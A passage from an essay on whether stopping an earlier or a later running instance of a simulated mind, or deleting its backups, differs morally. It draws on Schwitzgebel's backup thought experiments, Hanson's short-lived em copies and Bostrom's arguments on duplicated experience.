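# Whether Deleting Past Instances of a Simulated Mind Is Morally Different from Ending Its Future Instances

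## What counts as a past or a future instance of a simulated mind

A simulated mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The usual example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a human brain from a detailed enough scan. Nobody has made one, and nobody knows whether it would be conscious. Whoever controlled the computer could save the mind's complete state, copy it, and restart it from an earlier point. Two versions of one life, one further along than the other, could then run at the same time. If they were conscious, the moral questions would be whether it matters which one somebody destroys, and whether the conscious running time lost is the right measure of the difference.

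In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious robot neighbour, Shriya, who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya is restored from a backup five months old. To her, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. If the parachute had opened, but technicians had wrongly heard that she was dead and started the backup anyway, there would be two Shriyas in August, and only one would remember the summer and the knitting course she took then. If there were hardware for only one of them, deleting the March Shriya could seem the smaller loss, because she is merely the other one's past and the past is over. It could also seem the larger loss, because everything after March is still ahead of her. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that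 rapid AI progress may bring, lists as an open question what "death" means for a digital being that can branch and be restored from an earlier stored state.

### Instances, saved states and runs

An *instance* is one execution of a simulated mind on some hardware. The two Shriyas are two instances, but the term deliberately leaves open whether they are two people, because counting people here is hard. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, gave its respondents no rule for telling one digital mind from another, partly because its designers could not find a suitable one. Counting executions is easier, but it can also be ambiguous. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether a computer running one program might equally well count as several running in parallel, if we think of each wire in the circuit as subdivided. This worry is weaker when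 two instances run on separate machines and are at different points of a life.

A *saved state* is a stored record of a mind at one moment. It has no experiences unless someone runs it. Storing this record involves no computation, so it differs from sleep. A sleeping brain is still active, and a computer simulating sleep has to keep updating the simulated neurons.

Two instances of the same simulated mind can be running at once, at different points in the same life. The *earlier instance* is at a point the *later instance* has already lived through, and the later instance has memories the earlier one lacks. A *finished run* is a stretch of execution that has ended. To *rewind* a mind is to stop a later instance and resume from an earlier saved state.

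If the program is deterministic and restarts with exactly the same inputs as before, the second run repeats the first in every detail. This is a *replay*. According to Kent, a replay requires the computer to be isolated from the outside world, the simulated surroundings to be copied along with the mind, and any random numbers to come from a string fixed in advance and reused each time. If the inputs differ, the two instances become increasingly different, which is called *divergence*. The March Shriya starts to diverge as soon as she wakes in August, because her neighbour has news to tell her.

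### Order in a life and order on the clock

Calling the March Shriya "past" mixes two orderings. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) separates external time, which is time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. More precisely, personal time is the one ordering of a life's stages that follows the familiar pattern, in which infancy comes first, memories accumulate, and one condition changes gradually into the next. For most people, this ordering matches external time. Lewis compares a time traveller's life to a mountain railway, on which a place two miles due east may be nine miles down the line. If a traveller goes back a little way and talks to himself, two complete stages of him exist at the same external time but are far apart in his personal time.

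A simulated mind's *subjective time*, or time as the mind lives through it, can differ from clock time without a time machine, because an old state can be saved on a disk and run later. For example, an instance started today from a state saved last week comes before one that has been running all week if the two are ordered by memory, even though all its new experiences lie in the future on the clock. Subjective time can also pass at a different rate from clock time. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) takes the subjective duration of an experience to be clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. So an instance seven days behind an instance running at normal speed can catch up in one clock day if it runs eight times as fast, and at that moment neither is earlier in subjective time.

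Lewis's time traveller has a single line of personal time, in which his younger stages help cause his older ones. A restarted instance causes nothing in the instance ahead of it, so the comparison with time travel fails on this point. The later instance remembers its fourth day from the first run, and a second fourth day, run this afternoon on another machine, is not part of its history. The life forks at the saved state, and each branch has its own order from there, so stopping the earlier instance cannot undo anything in the later one. The earlier instance is "past" only in the sense that it is less far along in the life.

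Both branches have a claim to belong to the same life. Lewis holds that the stages of one person are connected by mostly gradual mental change, with each stage depending causally on the stages just before it. He uses the causal condition to rule out a demon's creature that happens to match some other person exactly when it is created. A restart from a saved state meets this condition, because the life that led up to the save shaped the file's contents.

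The order in which a computer runs the moments of a simulated life can differ only so much from their order within that life. In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man runs a software copy of himself out of sequence. The program skips ten seconds ahead, then computes the skipped states in reverse order. Egan has since conceded, in answers to his readers, that skipping over the intervening states would almost certainly be impossible. If so, an operator can repeat the early days of a life but cannot produce the tenth day until some instance has lived through the first nine.

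### Five things an operator might do

"Deleting the past" and "ending the future" of a simulated mind are loose phrases, and between them they cover at least five different acts.

Suppose a simulated mind has lived through a week, and an operator then wipes the logs and recordings of that week. This destroys evidence but removes no experience, because nothing done now can make the experience not have happened. Lewis argues that past events cannot change because change is a difference between earlier and later parts of a thing, and the events of a single moment have no such parts. A past event can go from forgotten to remembered, or back again, without the event itself changing.

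Pain makes this easier to see. A forum post titled *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* opens with a man whom someone tortures and then restores, in mind and body, to the condition he was in before. Its author takes it for granted that this is bad, although no trace of the pain survives. The post goes on to a simulated torture whose every step the computer stores on disk and later loads back into memory, one step after another. Several people replied that the suffering took place when the computer first worked the steps out, and that reloading them is probably harmless. Others doubted that anyone can draw a firm line between computing a state and reading it back. The doubt does not rescue the idea that erasing a record erases an experience. If playback were itself felt, wiping the recording would prevent some *further* experience, and the first run would stand as it was. (A log detailed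 enough to contain the mind's whole state at some moment is a saved state as well as a record, so wiping it has a second effect.)

Erasing a saved state that is not running has that second effect. Nobody experiences the erasure, but it removes the possibility of running the mind from that file. This can still be a wrong. In Schwitzgebel's example, a villain deletes Shriya's backup, and Schwitzgebel judges that he has wronged her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup and nobody ever notices. Schwitzgebel does not know how serious the wrong is, and wonders whether it resembles assault and how far it differs from ordinary reckless endangerment. Much must depend on what else exists. While Shriya is running, the file is insurance, but if no instance of her is running and there is no other copy, erasing the file ends her. A stored state may also be the only means of giving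 a mind something it is owed, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems partly so that people can compensate them later.

Stopping an earlier instance is different because that instance is running and, by assumption, conscious. This act also causes most of the confusion. In the order of the simulated life, it deletes part of the past, but in clock time, it cuts off a future. Someone who switches between these descriptions will find the act trivial at one moment and grave at the next. In an exact replay, the later instance already remembers everything the earlier one has experienced, so no memories are lost. If the replay has diverged, some are lost.

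Stopping a later instance destroys any memories the earlier one lacks, unless a recent saved state preserves them. Anders Sandberg, a brain emulation researcher quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, describes "partial deaths," in which an emulation dies taking a risk and is restored without the memories formed since its last backup. He says these do not seem as bad as ordinary death. Whether "partial" is the right word depends on what one thinks the stopped instance has lost and whether the continuing instance makes up for it.

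Finally, an operator can leave a stretch of life unrun by never starting a file or by cancelling a replay planned for tomorrow. This may prevent the same days of experience as stopping a running instance, but any complaint has to take a different form because there is no instance to interrupt. The two cases can be only seconds apart, since an operator might cancel a restart one second before it begins or stop it one second after, when somebody has already woken. Anyone who gives this distinction great weight has to explain why such a short delay matters so much.

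### Three assumptions

Arguments about deleting a simulated mind's past instances or ending its future ones usually assume that the simulation is conscious, that its life is worth living, and that identity can survive copying. Kent makes the same assumptions for the sake of his thought experiment, but explains why each might be false.

Kent's first doubt about whether an emulation would be conscious is empirical. Emulation works only if a finite set of features and processes in the brain suffices to account for all human behaviour, and nobody yet knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough. Even if it is, and the emulation behaves just like the person, consciousness does not follow unless one accepts functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation is all a mind needs. One can imagine theories on which the physical material matters too. Bostrom and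 Shulman state flatly that sufficiently faithful emulations of a human brain would be conscious, whatever they run on, though they do so in a list of propositions that they decline to endorse officially. If Kent's doubt about consciousness is justified, stopping an instance would presumably have no more moral weight in itself than closing a program.

Kent also has to assume that the life is worth living. A human mind alone in a computer might be wretched, so he gives it a simulated world full of apparent company. But it may be impossible to simulate convincing company without simulating actual people, and a life so deceived about its situation may have no value, however pleasant it seems. Kent therefore lets "one emulated life" stand for a whole community, as large and long-lasting as it takes to remove the worry. The assumption matters because, if the life were bad, the comparisons would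 reverse, and an instance with many days ahead of it would have the most reason to want to be stopped.

Kent says the most about the assumption concerning identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory and character that link a person at one time to a person at another, and that there is no further fact beyond it. Kent agrees that nobody can point to such a fact at present, but he does not think this settles what people will come to believe. He offers fatherhood as a partial analogy. Before genetics, if a mother had had several recent partners, one could reasonably have said that being the father consisted in accepting the role and having others accept it. The discovery of DNA then revealed a further fact, which many people turned out to care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise show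 that a person can have only one true successor, even if two candidates function identically. Human identity might even prove impossible to copy, just as physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, propose that emulation can amount to survival, much as waking from a coma does. If copying preserves what matters, each of the two Shriyas has some claim to carry on the life that ran up to March, and the survival of one may make the loss of the other less bad. If it does not, at least one of them is a new person with someone else's memories, and it is far less clear why another person's survival should console her.

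### A mind with twenty days to live

In a simple example, a simulated mind is due to live 20 subjective days, each worth one unit of value. The mind is deterministic and its world is self-contained, so the same state with the same inputs always produces the same days. One instance has finished day 10, and the operator has just started another from the state saved at the end of day 3. Only one of the two may continue. Stopping an instance is painless, neither instance knows about the other, and nobody outside the computer will be affected.

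If both could continue, at one subjective day per clock day, their lives would line up like this:

| Clock days | First instance lives | Second instance lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | days 1–3 | (not yet started) |
| 4–10 | days 4–10 | (not yet started) |
| 11–17 | days 11–17 | days 4–10 |
| 18–20 | days 18–20 | days 11–13 |
| 21–27 | (life complete) | days 14–20 |

The choice comes at the end of clock day 10. Keeping the second instance and stopping the first rewinds the mind by a week. The second instance then lives days 4 to 10 as a replay, followed by days 11 to 20 for the first time. If the first instance is kept instead, it goes straight on to day 11. Either way, days 11 to 20 happen exactly once. The choice determines whether days 4 to 10 happen a second time and which of the two conscious instances stops.

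The second instance counts for more if we measure *total runtime*, the summed duration of all conscious instances including repeated stretches, because it has seventeen days left to run and the first has ten. The repeated week adds nothing if we measure *distinct experience*, which counts identical stretches once however often they run. Kent's argument about replicated lives bears on which measure to use. All of this assumes that the inputs stay the same. If the operator changes one input on day 4 and the change makes a lasting difference, the second instance diverges from the first. No instance will then have already lived the second one's remaining days, and if the operator stops the first instance, its days 11 to 20 will never happen.

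## Thought experiments about rewinding a mind and restoring it from a backup

We could describe rewinding a mind by a week as a death followed by a restoration, or as amnesia about the past week. The facts about the computer are the same either way, so writers on the subject tend to tell stories and change one detail at a time to see when one description starts to sound wrong.

### Reloading a whole world

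In one thought experiment, a programmer wants a simulated world to contain a time machine that can change the past. This is easy with enough computing power. The computer holds the current state of the world in memory, applies the simulated laws of physics to get the next state, and saves a copy to disk every nanosecond. At 9pm in the simulated world, a traveller sets the time machine for 8pm. The computer loads the state it saved at 8pm, adds the traveller and her machine, and continues from there.

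For the people she meets, the hour between eight and nine has not happened yet, but the computer has already simulated it once and is now simulating another hour from the same starting point. Loading the 8pm state overwrote the 9pm world, and the computer will never compute what would have come next in it. On one view, this amounts to ending a world and killing everyone in it. Time travel stories rarely present it that way, perhaps because the traveller steps out among the same people she left, all apparently fine.

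The traveller is an exception because she still remembers the lost hour, which makes her a later instance surrounded by earlier ones. The loaded state also includes her own 8pm self, so the world now contains two of her.

For most other people, the rewind destroys an hour of memories, and "killing" may sound too strong for that, but the loss depends on how far back she goes. If she goes back fifty years, the saved state contains almost nobody who is now under fifty, and her arrival may change enough that many of their parents never meet. These younger people have no earlier instance to carry on for them, so the rewind ends their lives. Meanwhile, everyone who died during those fifty years is alive again.

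One objection to the blunt verdict is that ordinary time does much the same thing. People change slightly between 8pm and 9pm, and nobody mourns their 8pm selves. The reply depends on defining death as having no future self who is continuous with one's present self. This continuity cannot require the same particles, because a living body keeps replacing them, but it may require the later self to descend causally from the earlier one. In ordinary life, the 8pm person has such a future self at 9pm. After the rewind, the 8pm person has two futures, one in each version of the hour, and the 9pm person has none. So on this definition, the people in the 9pm world die, even though their 8pm selves still have a future.

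The definition has trouble with very short losses. Suppose a surgeon copies someone's brain into a computer and kills the body a few milliseconds later. Nobody inherits those milliseconds of brain activity, so the definition seems to imply that somebody has died. If the surgeon instead kills the body a few milliseconds before making the copy, nothing is lost and the person has only moved. It is hard to believe that a few milliseconds could decide whether someone has died. The problem is worse with the nanosecond saves. If the computer detects a hardware fault, reloads the last saved state and tries again, everyone in the simulated world loses at most a nanosecond, but the definition counts this as the death of the entire population.

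One response is that "death" is an everyday word, like "table," and stops applying when we describe people as physical systems. Another is that death comes in degrees, so losing a nanosecond hardly counts. A defender of the definition could also say that a person survives if somebody carries on from a state *close enough* to their last one. But the defender would then have to say how close is enough, and a state from an hour earlier might qualify.

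Sleep, which is often used as a comparison, shows at most that people can survive an interruption in consciousness, because a sleeper wakes with the memories of the evening before. A better comparison is a web browser that crashes and reopens as it was five minutes ago. It has lost something, as a rewound mind would have, but few people have firm views about whether it is still the same session.

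A different objection is that if the programmer refuses to rewind, the people who would have lived through the altered hour never do. Only one of two nearly identical populations can have a future, and it is not obvious why the one already running should take priority. One answer is to consider only the people who will exist if nobody interferes, which saves us from worrying about endless possible futures but seems like a rule chosen for convenience. A better answer is that the 9pm people already exist and have plans for 10pm, whereas nobody is living the altered hour until the computer runs it. But this answer relies heavily on the difference between stopping an instance and never starting one.

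It also matters whether the programmer had to choose. Suppose someone kills a man and replaces him with a near-perfect copy a second later. If it was possible to make the copy without killing him, there could have been two good lives instead of one. The same applies to worlds. Let V be the value of the 9pm world's future, and suppose the new 8pm world has a future worth about as much. With room for both, running both gives about 2V and rewinding gives V. The rewind therefore costs V, which is as much as destroying a world without making any copy of it. If there is room for only one, either choice gives about V, and the rewind costs very little. (Whether an exact replay adds any value is disputed, but here the traveller's arrival makes the two histories diverge.)

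This argument explains the wrong entirely by what else the computer could have been running, which cannot be the full explanation. Suppose the computer has room for only one world, and whenever that world reaches 9pm, the programmer reloads 8pm with some small change. According to the argument, each reload does almost no harm, because another pleasant hour begins at once. A thousand reloads give a thousand pleasant hours, as much running time as six weeks of uninterrupted history. But nobody in that world ever reaches 10pm, and if that is bad for them, the reason is not a shortage of running time.

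If past, present and future are equally real, the lost hour still exists, and the rewind has only cut it off from what would have followed. People who hold this view may find some consolation in that, but the same is true of the life of anyone who has died, so it does not show that rewinding a world is better than killing the people in it.

### Restoring Shriya from older and older backups

In the time machine case, nearly everybody loses the same hour, whereas Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* considers one person and varies the age of her backup. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. Schwitzgebel says she dies only in the sense that Mario does in a video game, by losing progress and going back to a save point. He thinks this is so different from human and animal death that it deserves another word. Still, five months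 is not trivial, and he leaves open whether she has lost that part of her life or just forgotten it.

Suppose Shriya could not afford a backup for ten years, so she dies at thirty-five and comes back at twenty-five. Or suppose her last backup was made when she was five. Schwitzgebel says this would be much more like death, because the new Shriya would be nothing like the old one and would probably grow into a very different person. There is no obvious point between five months and thirty years at which forgetting becomes dying, so he asks whether death is a matter of degree.

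In these examples, the older the backup is, the more of her life Shriya loses and the less the person who wakes up is like her. But a recent, faulty backup could lose little of her life and still produce someone very different. Schwitzgebel thinks small errors would be acceptable, since people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day. But if the restored Shriya had very different values and habits, she would merely resemble the original, however little time had passed since the backup. So the degree of death cannot depend on lost time alone. Losing an uneventful decade might even matter less than losing five months in which Shriya changed her mind about everything.

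The childhood backup is a problem for anyone who measures the loss by running time. If Shriya will live to ninety either way, restoring her at thirty-five gives her fifty-five more years, and restoring her at five gives her eighty-five. By that measure, the earliest backup is the best one to use. But Schwitzgebel thinks restoring her from that backup comes closest to death, and most people would probably agree.

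He also asks which of the old Shriya's rights and duties the new one takes over. She receives the original's possessions, so nobody else inherits them. But suppose the original promised in July to give some lectures in China, and the new Shriya, who does not remember promising, dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should keep the promise if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. Similar questions arise about whether she should accept a Nobel Prize for work the original did after the backup, or go to prison for a crime the original committed in July.

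Schwitzgebel gives Shriya a clever defence against the criminal charge. If technicians had immediately installed the March backup in a second body, she would have spent the summer living her own life, and nobody would hold her responsible for what the other Shriya did in July. The only difference in the actual case is that they waited to install her.

This defence may also undermine her claim to the house. A second Shriya installed in March would not have owned the first one's house, either. If the delay doesn't affect her guilt, why should it affect her property? She could answer that the house, unlike the crime, needs someone to take it over once the original is gone. But then she gets the house because she is the closest successor available, which could be true even if the original Shriya is dead.

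In another variation, the restored Shriya falls into an unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that a third Shriya, restored from a state saved before the depression, will find a happier way forward. Schwitzgebel asks whether this is suicide. If a restored mind is the same person, it looks more like a drastic treatment with memory loss as a side effect. Otherwise, one woman has killed herself and another will benefit. The plan could also fail because, as a reader named Steven Marlow suggests in the comments, a restored mind may keep making the mistake that led to its end. The third Shriya will not remember what went wrong, and if the cause lies in her character rather than the events of those months, she may well become depressed again.

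The age of the backup also seems to affect what other people owe Shriya. Schwitzgebel asks whether killing the restored Shriya would be murder, and whether it matters if her backup is ten days or ten years old. Then he imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and her housemate Alaleh, who both have backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the humans, but he is less sure if the backups are ten years old or date from childhood.

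The obvious reason to save the humans is that they would lose everything, while the other two would lose seven months. One can accept this reason without thinking that Shriya's life counts for less. But Schwitzgebel points out that if irreplaceable humans always come first, being impossible to restore becomes a kind of privilege, and AI people will not have fully equal rights. The same problem arises if healthcare subsidies favour humans over AI people whose upkeep costs just as much. Shriya's losses could also add up to nearly three years if she came second in five fires and lost seven months each time, even though each decision might have seemed reasonable.

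Another reader, Benjamin C. Kinney, says that we should obviously mourn the old Shriya, because we mourn much smaller things, such as a broken mug or a wasted afternoon. He is probably right, but because we also mourn when nobody has died, mourning her does not settle whether her loss counts as a death.

### Deleting a backup that nobody ever needs

In most of these cases an instance stops, but none does when Dr. Evil, the villain in Schwitzgebel's example, deletes a backup that Shriya never needs. Schwitzgebel thinks the wrong lies in the risk. If he is right, we can estimate how large it is.

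Suppose that Shriya has fifty years left to live and a one in a hundred chance of a fatal accident before her next backup. In an accident, she would lose a few months if the file were still in storage, but fifty years if Dr. Evil had deleted it. The expected loss from the deletion is therefore about six months of life (one per cent of fifty years). In ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, though, she loses no time. If we count only the conscious time that somebody actually loses, we will find nothing wrong in those cases. To condemn Dr. Evil every time, we have to count the risk itself, or something else he did to her.

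This something else could plausibly be that Dr. Evil has left Shriya making decisions on a false belief about what she stands to lose. Schwitzgebel suggests that the backup may be why she was so willing to parachute. If so, she may jump out of an aeroplane thinking that she is risking one summer when she is risking her life, and she would have grounds for complaint even if she landed safely.

Schwitzgebel asks whether the wrong of deleting the file depends on who the restored Shriya would be. If she would be the same person, deleting the file is like secretly removing someone's reserve parachute. If she would be a different but similar person, the file could never have saved Shriya's life, and deleting it is more like destroying her will. Shriya has still lost something she paid for and cared about.

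He also asks how well other people must look after the backups, and whether the public should pay for storage when an AI person cannot. A careless storage company could expose Shriya to the same danger as Dr. Evil does, but without malice. The danger would be smaller if she made backups more often. With one every five minutes, she would have 288 files from each day, and losing any one would hardly matter.

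### Copies that last for a working day

The five-minute figure comes from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict a society of brain emulations, or "ems." He thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least that often. He also predicts that most ems will be temporary copies, which he calls "spurs." An em would create a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would retire or end before the day was over. Many spur tasks would take about an hour of subjective time.

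Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the em doesn't learn from the work. Sometimes the forgetting is useful. For instance, a police spur could search private information, report any crimes it found, and then end, leaving no memory of the rest.

By evening, the spur has lived through a day that the original does not remember. If the original was paused all day, ending the spur amounts to rewinding the em to the morning. If the original spent the day doing something else, ending the spur stops one of two instances that have diverged.

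In *Book Review*, a reviewer at the blog Slate Star Codex imagines an em surgeon who has slept for one night and is ready for work. Her employer saves her in this state and starts a copy. When the copy gets tired, it finishes its current operation, and the employer deletes it and starts another from the same file. The employer can repeat this forever without the surgeon ever needing another night's sleep. After ten years, the copies have done ten years of surgery, but none remembers more than one shift of it.

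In another of the reviewer's examples, an em goes on holiday every day, and every morning the employer makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours, and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holiday, which keeps it cheerful. Yet the em spends over 99.9% of its conscious time at work. If the work were miserable, any copy's account of its life so far would be completely misleading, because the copy would remember none of the bad days.

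### Whether ending a copy is like forgetting a party

Hanson thinks ems will see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember," rather than as death. He defends a similar comparison in his essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, which *Book Review* recommends to unconvinced readers. If you went to a party and took a drug that erased your memory of it, you would not normally think that anybody had died. The comparison suggests that if you would accept losing an evening this way, you should not mind the end of a spur that has existed for only one evening.

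One objection is that no ordinary drug does what a rewind does. The guest who wakes up the next morning has still developed out of the guest who was at the party. Even if he remembers nothing, the party still affects him. He may have a hangover, sore feet, or a vague dislike of someone he met there. A spur affects the original only through whatever work it handed in. To imitate a rewind, the drug would have to store the guest's complete brain state when he took it and restore that state afterwards. If he took it halfway through a sentence, he would finish the sentence when it wore off. If he had forgotten a name during the party for some unrelated reason, he would know it again.

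Hanson could reply that we should imagine a drug like this. But then it is much less clear that nobody dies at the party. We are relaxed about forgotten evenings because we know what ordinary forgetting is like, and the perfect drug is different. Anyone who believes that survival requires a later self caused by the present one should say that the guest at midnight has no future, just like the people in the 9pm world. So the comparison reassures us only if we imagine an ordinary drug, which does not do the same thing as ending a spur.

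The two cases also look different from the subject's point of view. At midnight, the guest can look forward to going home and having breakfast, even though he will not remember the party. The spur knows that *someone* with most of its memories will have breakfast, but that someone is already in another room.

Exolymph (2016), a newsletter, accuses Hanson of treating a cloned consciousness as if it were a continuous one. It quotes an argument about a person who is copied to Mars. If the original stays on Earth, he will still feel that he is on Earth, because his consciousness will not jump or split. The argument concludes that if the copying destroys him, he is gone, however similar the person on Mars may be. This is a natural way to think about a spur, but it assumes that a person follows one stream of experience. Hanson's ems would deny this, as would anyone who agrees with Bostrom and Shulman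 that an emulation can amount to survival. The argument shows that the original would not feel himself arrive on Mars if he were still on Earth, but it does not establish what happens to him if the copying destroys him.

Consent does not remove the problem either. The em agrees in the morning to make a copy that will end in the evening, and the copy, called a spur, remembers agreeing. But by evening the spur may have reconsidered and changed its mind, and it is unclear why a spur that is enjoying its existence would choose to stop. This question is more pressing because Hanson predicts that an em could retire very cheaply by running slowly. In the reviewer's example, if running at normal speed costs $100 a year, running at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents a year, which $10 invested at one per cent interest would cover indefinitely. The em would then experience about a week every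 twenty years.

Storing the spur as a file would use even fewer resources. So the employer can rarely claim there was no room for both instances, though there may not have been room to run both at full speed. This makes it harder to justify erasing a spur that wants to continue. Pausing it is easier to justify if somebody might really restart it.

Short-lived copies can also be defended without appealing to forgetting. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicts that most uploaded minds would value life even when it is hard or short. One could then say that the spur does die in the evening, but a day of life was better than none. This defense does not fit well with the comparison to a party. If ending the spur is only forgetting, nobody has lived a short life, because one person has lived a long life and forgotten part of it. If the spur has a short life of its own, the end of that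 life matters to the spur, and the original's survival is no comfort.

Hanson's ems are calm about ending copies, but this is weak evidence that they are right. The reviewer explains that it hardly matters whether ending a copy is really death, because some ems will believe it is not and volunteer for short-term work, and the economy will leave the others behind. This process would favour the convenient belief whether or not it was true. It could work equally well without the belief, by favouring ems that are willing to die, just as honeybees sacrifice themselves for the hive, presumably without a theory of personal identity.

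Human reactions are open to a similar doubt, because our fear of death developed when nobody had a backup. We can still learn from these cases what our reactions depend on. If killing Shriya seems much worse to us when her backup is ten years old instead of ten days old, we care about how much of her would be missing afterwards. If ending a spur seems worse once we hear that it could have retired for ten cents a year, we also care about the alternatives. But the cases can't show that someone who reacts differently to either change is wrong. For that, we would need an argument about what death takes away from a person.

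## Thought experiments about running the same life twice

In the twenty-day example, the second instance has more to lose than the first only if the week it would replay has value, which depends on whether living a good week twice is better than living it once.

Someone who thinks running the same life twice is no better than running it once could mean that the second run produces no further experience, or that it produces an experience exactly like the first but this experience has no value. These claims are easy to confuse, but the arguments for them are different.

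### Whether identical runs share an experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or one. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*. The question is about the number of experiences, not persons, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, and two people might share a single experience.

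Bostrom argues for Duplication by pointing to what Unification implies. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no hedonistic reason not to make it. Bostrom also finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an identical brain state exists somewhere else.

Such a match may well exist. Bostrom says the universe is quite likely infinite, and random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere. If so, Unification implies that nobody could cause or prevent a pain, because every possible pain would be felt anyway.

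A reply signed Bruno, sent to a mailing list in 2008, calls this "wishful thinking." Bostrom can answer that we are more confident that torturers cause pain than we are of any theory that denies it, so he need not reject Unification only because its consequences are unwelcome. Bruno suggests that some histories are rarer than others, and that ethics survives because of these relative differences. This seems to make numbers matter again in another form, so it does little to help someone who wants to ignore copies. Duplication also has a problem here, because adding one pain to an infinite number leaves an infinite number, but it does allow us to say that the torturer caused that particular pain.

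Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Most observers who measure it will read 2.7, and a few will read 3.1. We can trust our own reading because accurate readings are far more common. But if the universe contains every possible experience, and identical experiences count once, there are presumably as many distinct experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7. Accurate readings would then no longer be more common, so our own reading would not be evidence of the actual temperature.

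His last argument appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had already occurred elsewhere. A defender of Unification could answer that at 10:34 your brain becomes a second physical basis for an experience that already has one, rather than going blank. This answer works fairly well for two brains running at the same time, but less well for a replay. The two instances' weeks would be a single experience that happened on clock days 4 to 10 and again on clock days 11 to 17. If the operator stopped the second instance on clock day 13, the only effect on the experience would be that it occurred on fewer dates.

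Arnold Zuboff, the only defender of Unification whom Bostrom could find, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the brain matter has changed ends. If you started out as one of these brains, you would finish at the other end of the table without there being any moment at which you crossed it. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout. Whether the brains changed places or stayed put and exchanged their matter may be a puzzle about identity, but the number of experiences is the same either way.

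If Bostrom is right, the second instance has a week of experience when it replays days 4 to 10. Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that two runs of a program yield "twice as much" conscious experience as one, even on the same computer. Neither work shows that twice as much experience is twice as good.

### Fractions of a mind

Duplication requires a way to count runs, which may be impossible if Kent's worry about subdivided wires is right. Bostrom responds by splitting a computer in stages. He first imagines a plane running along the length of a copper wire, which changes nothing. He then replaces the plane with a thin sheet of insulation, and finally moves the two halves of the wire far apart. Doing this to every part of the computer produces two computers running the same mind.

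He argues that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs. So being able to imagine a line through a computer does not make it two computers.

Engineers could also insulate the circuit gradually. If they duplicate one section at a time, a fragment of the experience doubles once the separate section is large enough to support that fragment by itself. If they instead insert a leaky insulator everywhere and slowly improve it, no fragment doubles before the others, and Bostrom thinks the whole experience may double by degrees.

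The same thing can happen with a single computer. Suppose each of its components gives the right output only 99% of the time, but by luck they all work perfectly during one run. If the components were fully reliable, the computer would certainly have run the program, but if their outputs were effectively coin tosses, it would only have behaved by chance as if it had. It isn't plausible that all the experience suddenly vanishes at some point between these extremes, so Bostrom suggests that the amount of experience falls smoothly, which means a system might support 0.85 of a mind.

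On his view, a pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 units and feel exactly the same. There would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a headache instead of two. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the related question of whether pains of the same intensity can differ in their degree of consciousness.

This could affect our choice between the two instances. If the second instance's hardware were so unreliable that it counted as half a mind, its seventeen days would count as 8.5, less than the first instance's ten. The second instance would notice nothing unusual. Bostrom mentions the more cautious view that in such cases there is no definite answer to whether the computer has run the program.

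### Whether the number of copies is well defined

The forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and therefore cannot matter. The post's main example is a computer made of falling dominoes, which could in principle run any program, including a conscious one. If someone saws every domino in half, are there now two minds? If someone runs the program by hand on paper, does a thicker pencil create a second mind?

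Under Bostrom's test, the halves of the dominoes are two computers once they stand apart, because either set could fall differently from the other. The thicker pencil line still works as one line. But it is strange to think that sawing dominoes in half could double the happiness in a room, and this seems to attract people to the Ignore-Copies view. *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* makes the similar point that running two identical simulations of a person for a hundred years seems no better than running one on a computer with transistors twice the usual size, or running one at half speed for two hundred years.

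But a quantity that is not well defined may still matter. Nobody can say exactly how many hills there are in Scotland, because it is unclear where some of them end, but Scotland clearly has more than the Netherlands. It can also be hard in practice to tell where one moral patient stops and another starts, because one piece of hardware or software can serve many roles, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes. Our two instances are easier to tell apart, because the operator can stop either without affecting the other.

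The Ignore-Copies view may also conflict with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, when Alice measures a particle that could be found in either of two states, the world branches, and a different copy of her sees each result. Physicists calculate the probability of each result using the Born rule, which squares the size of a number attached to each branch. But if both results certainly happen, it is unclear what these probabilities refer to.

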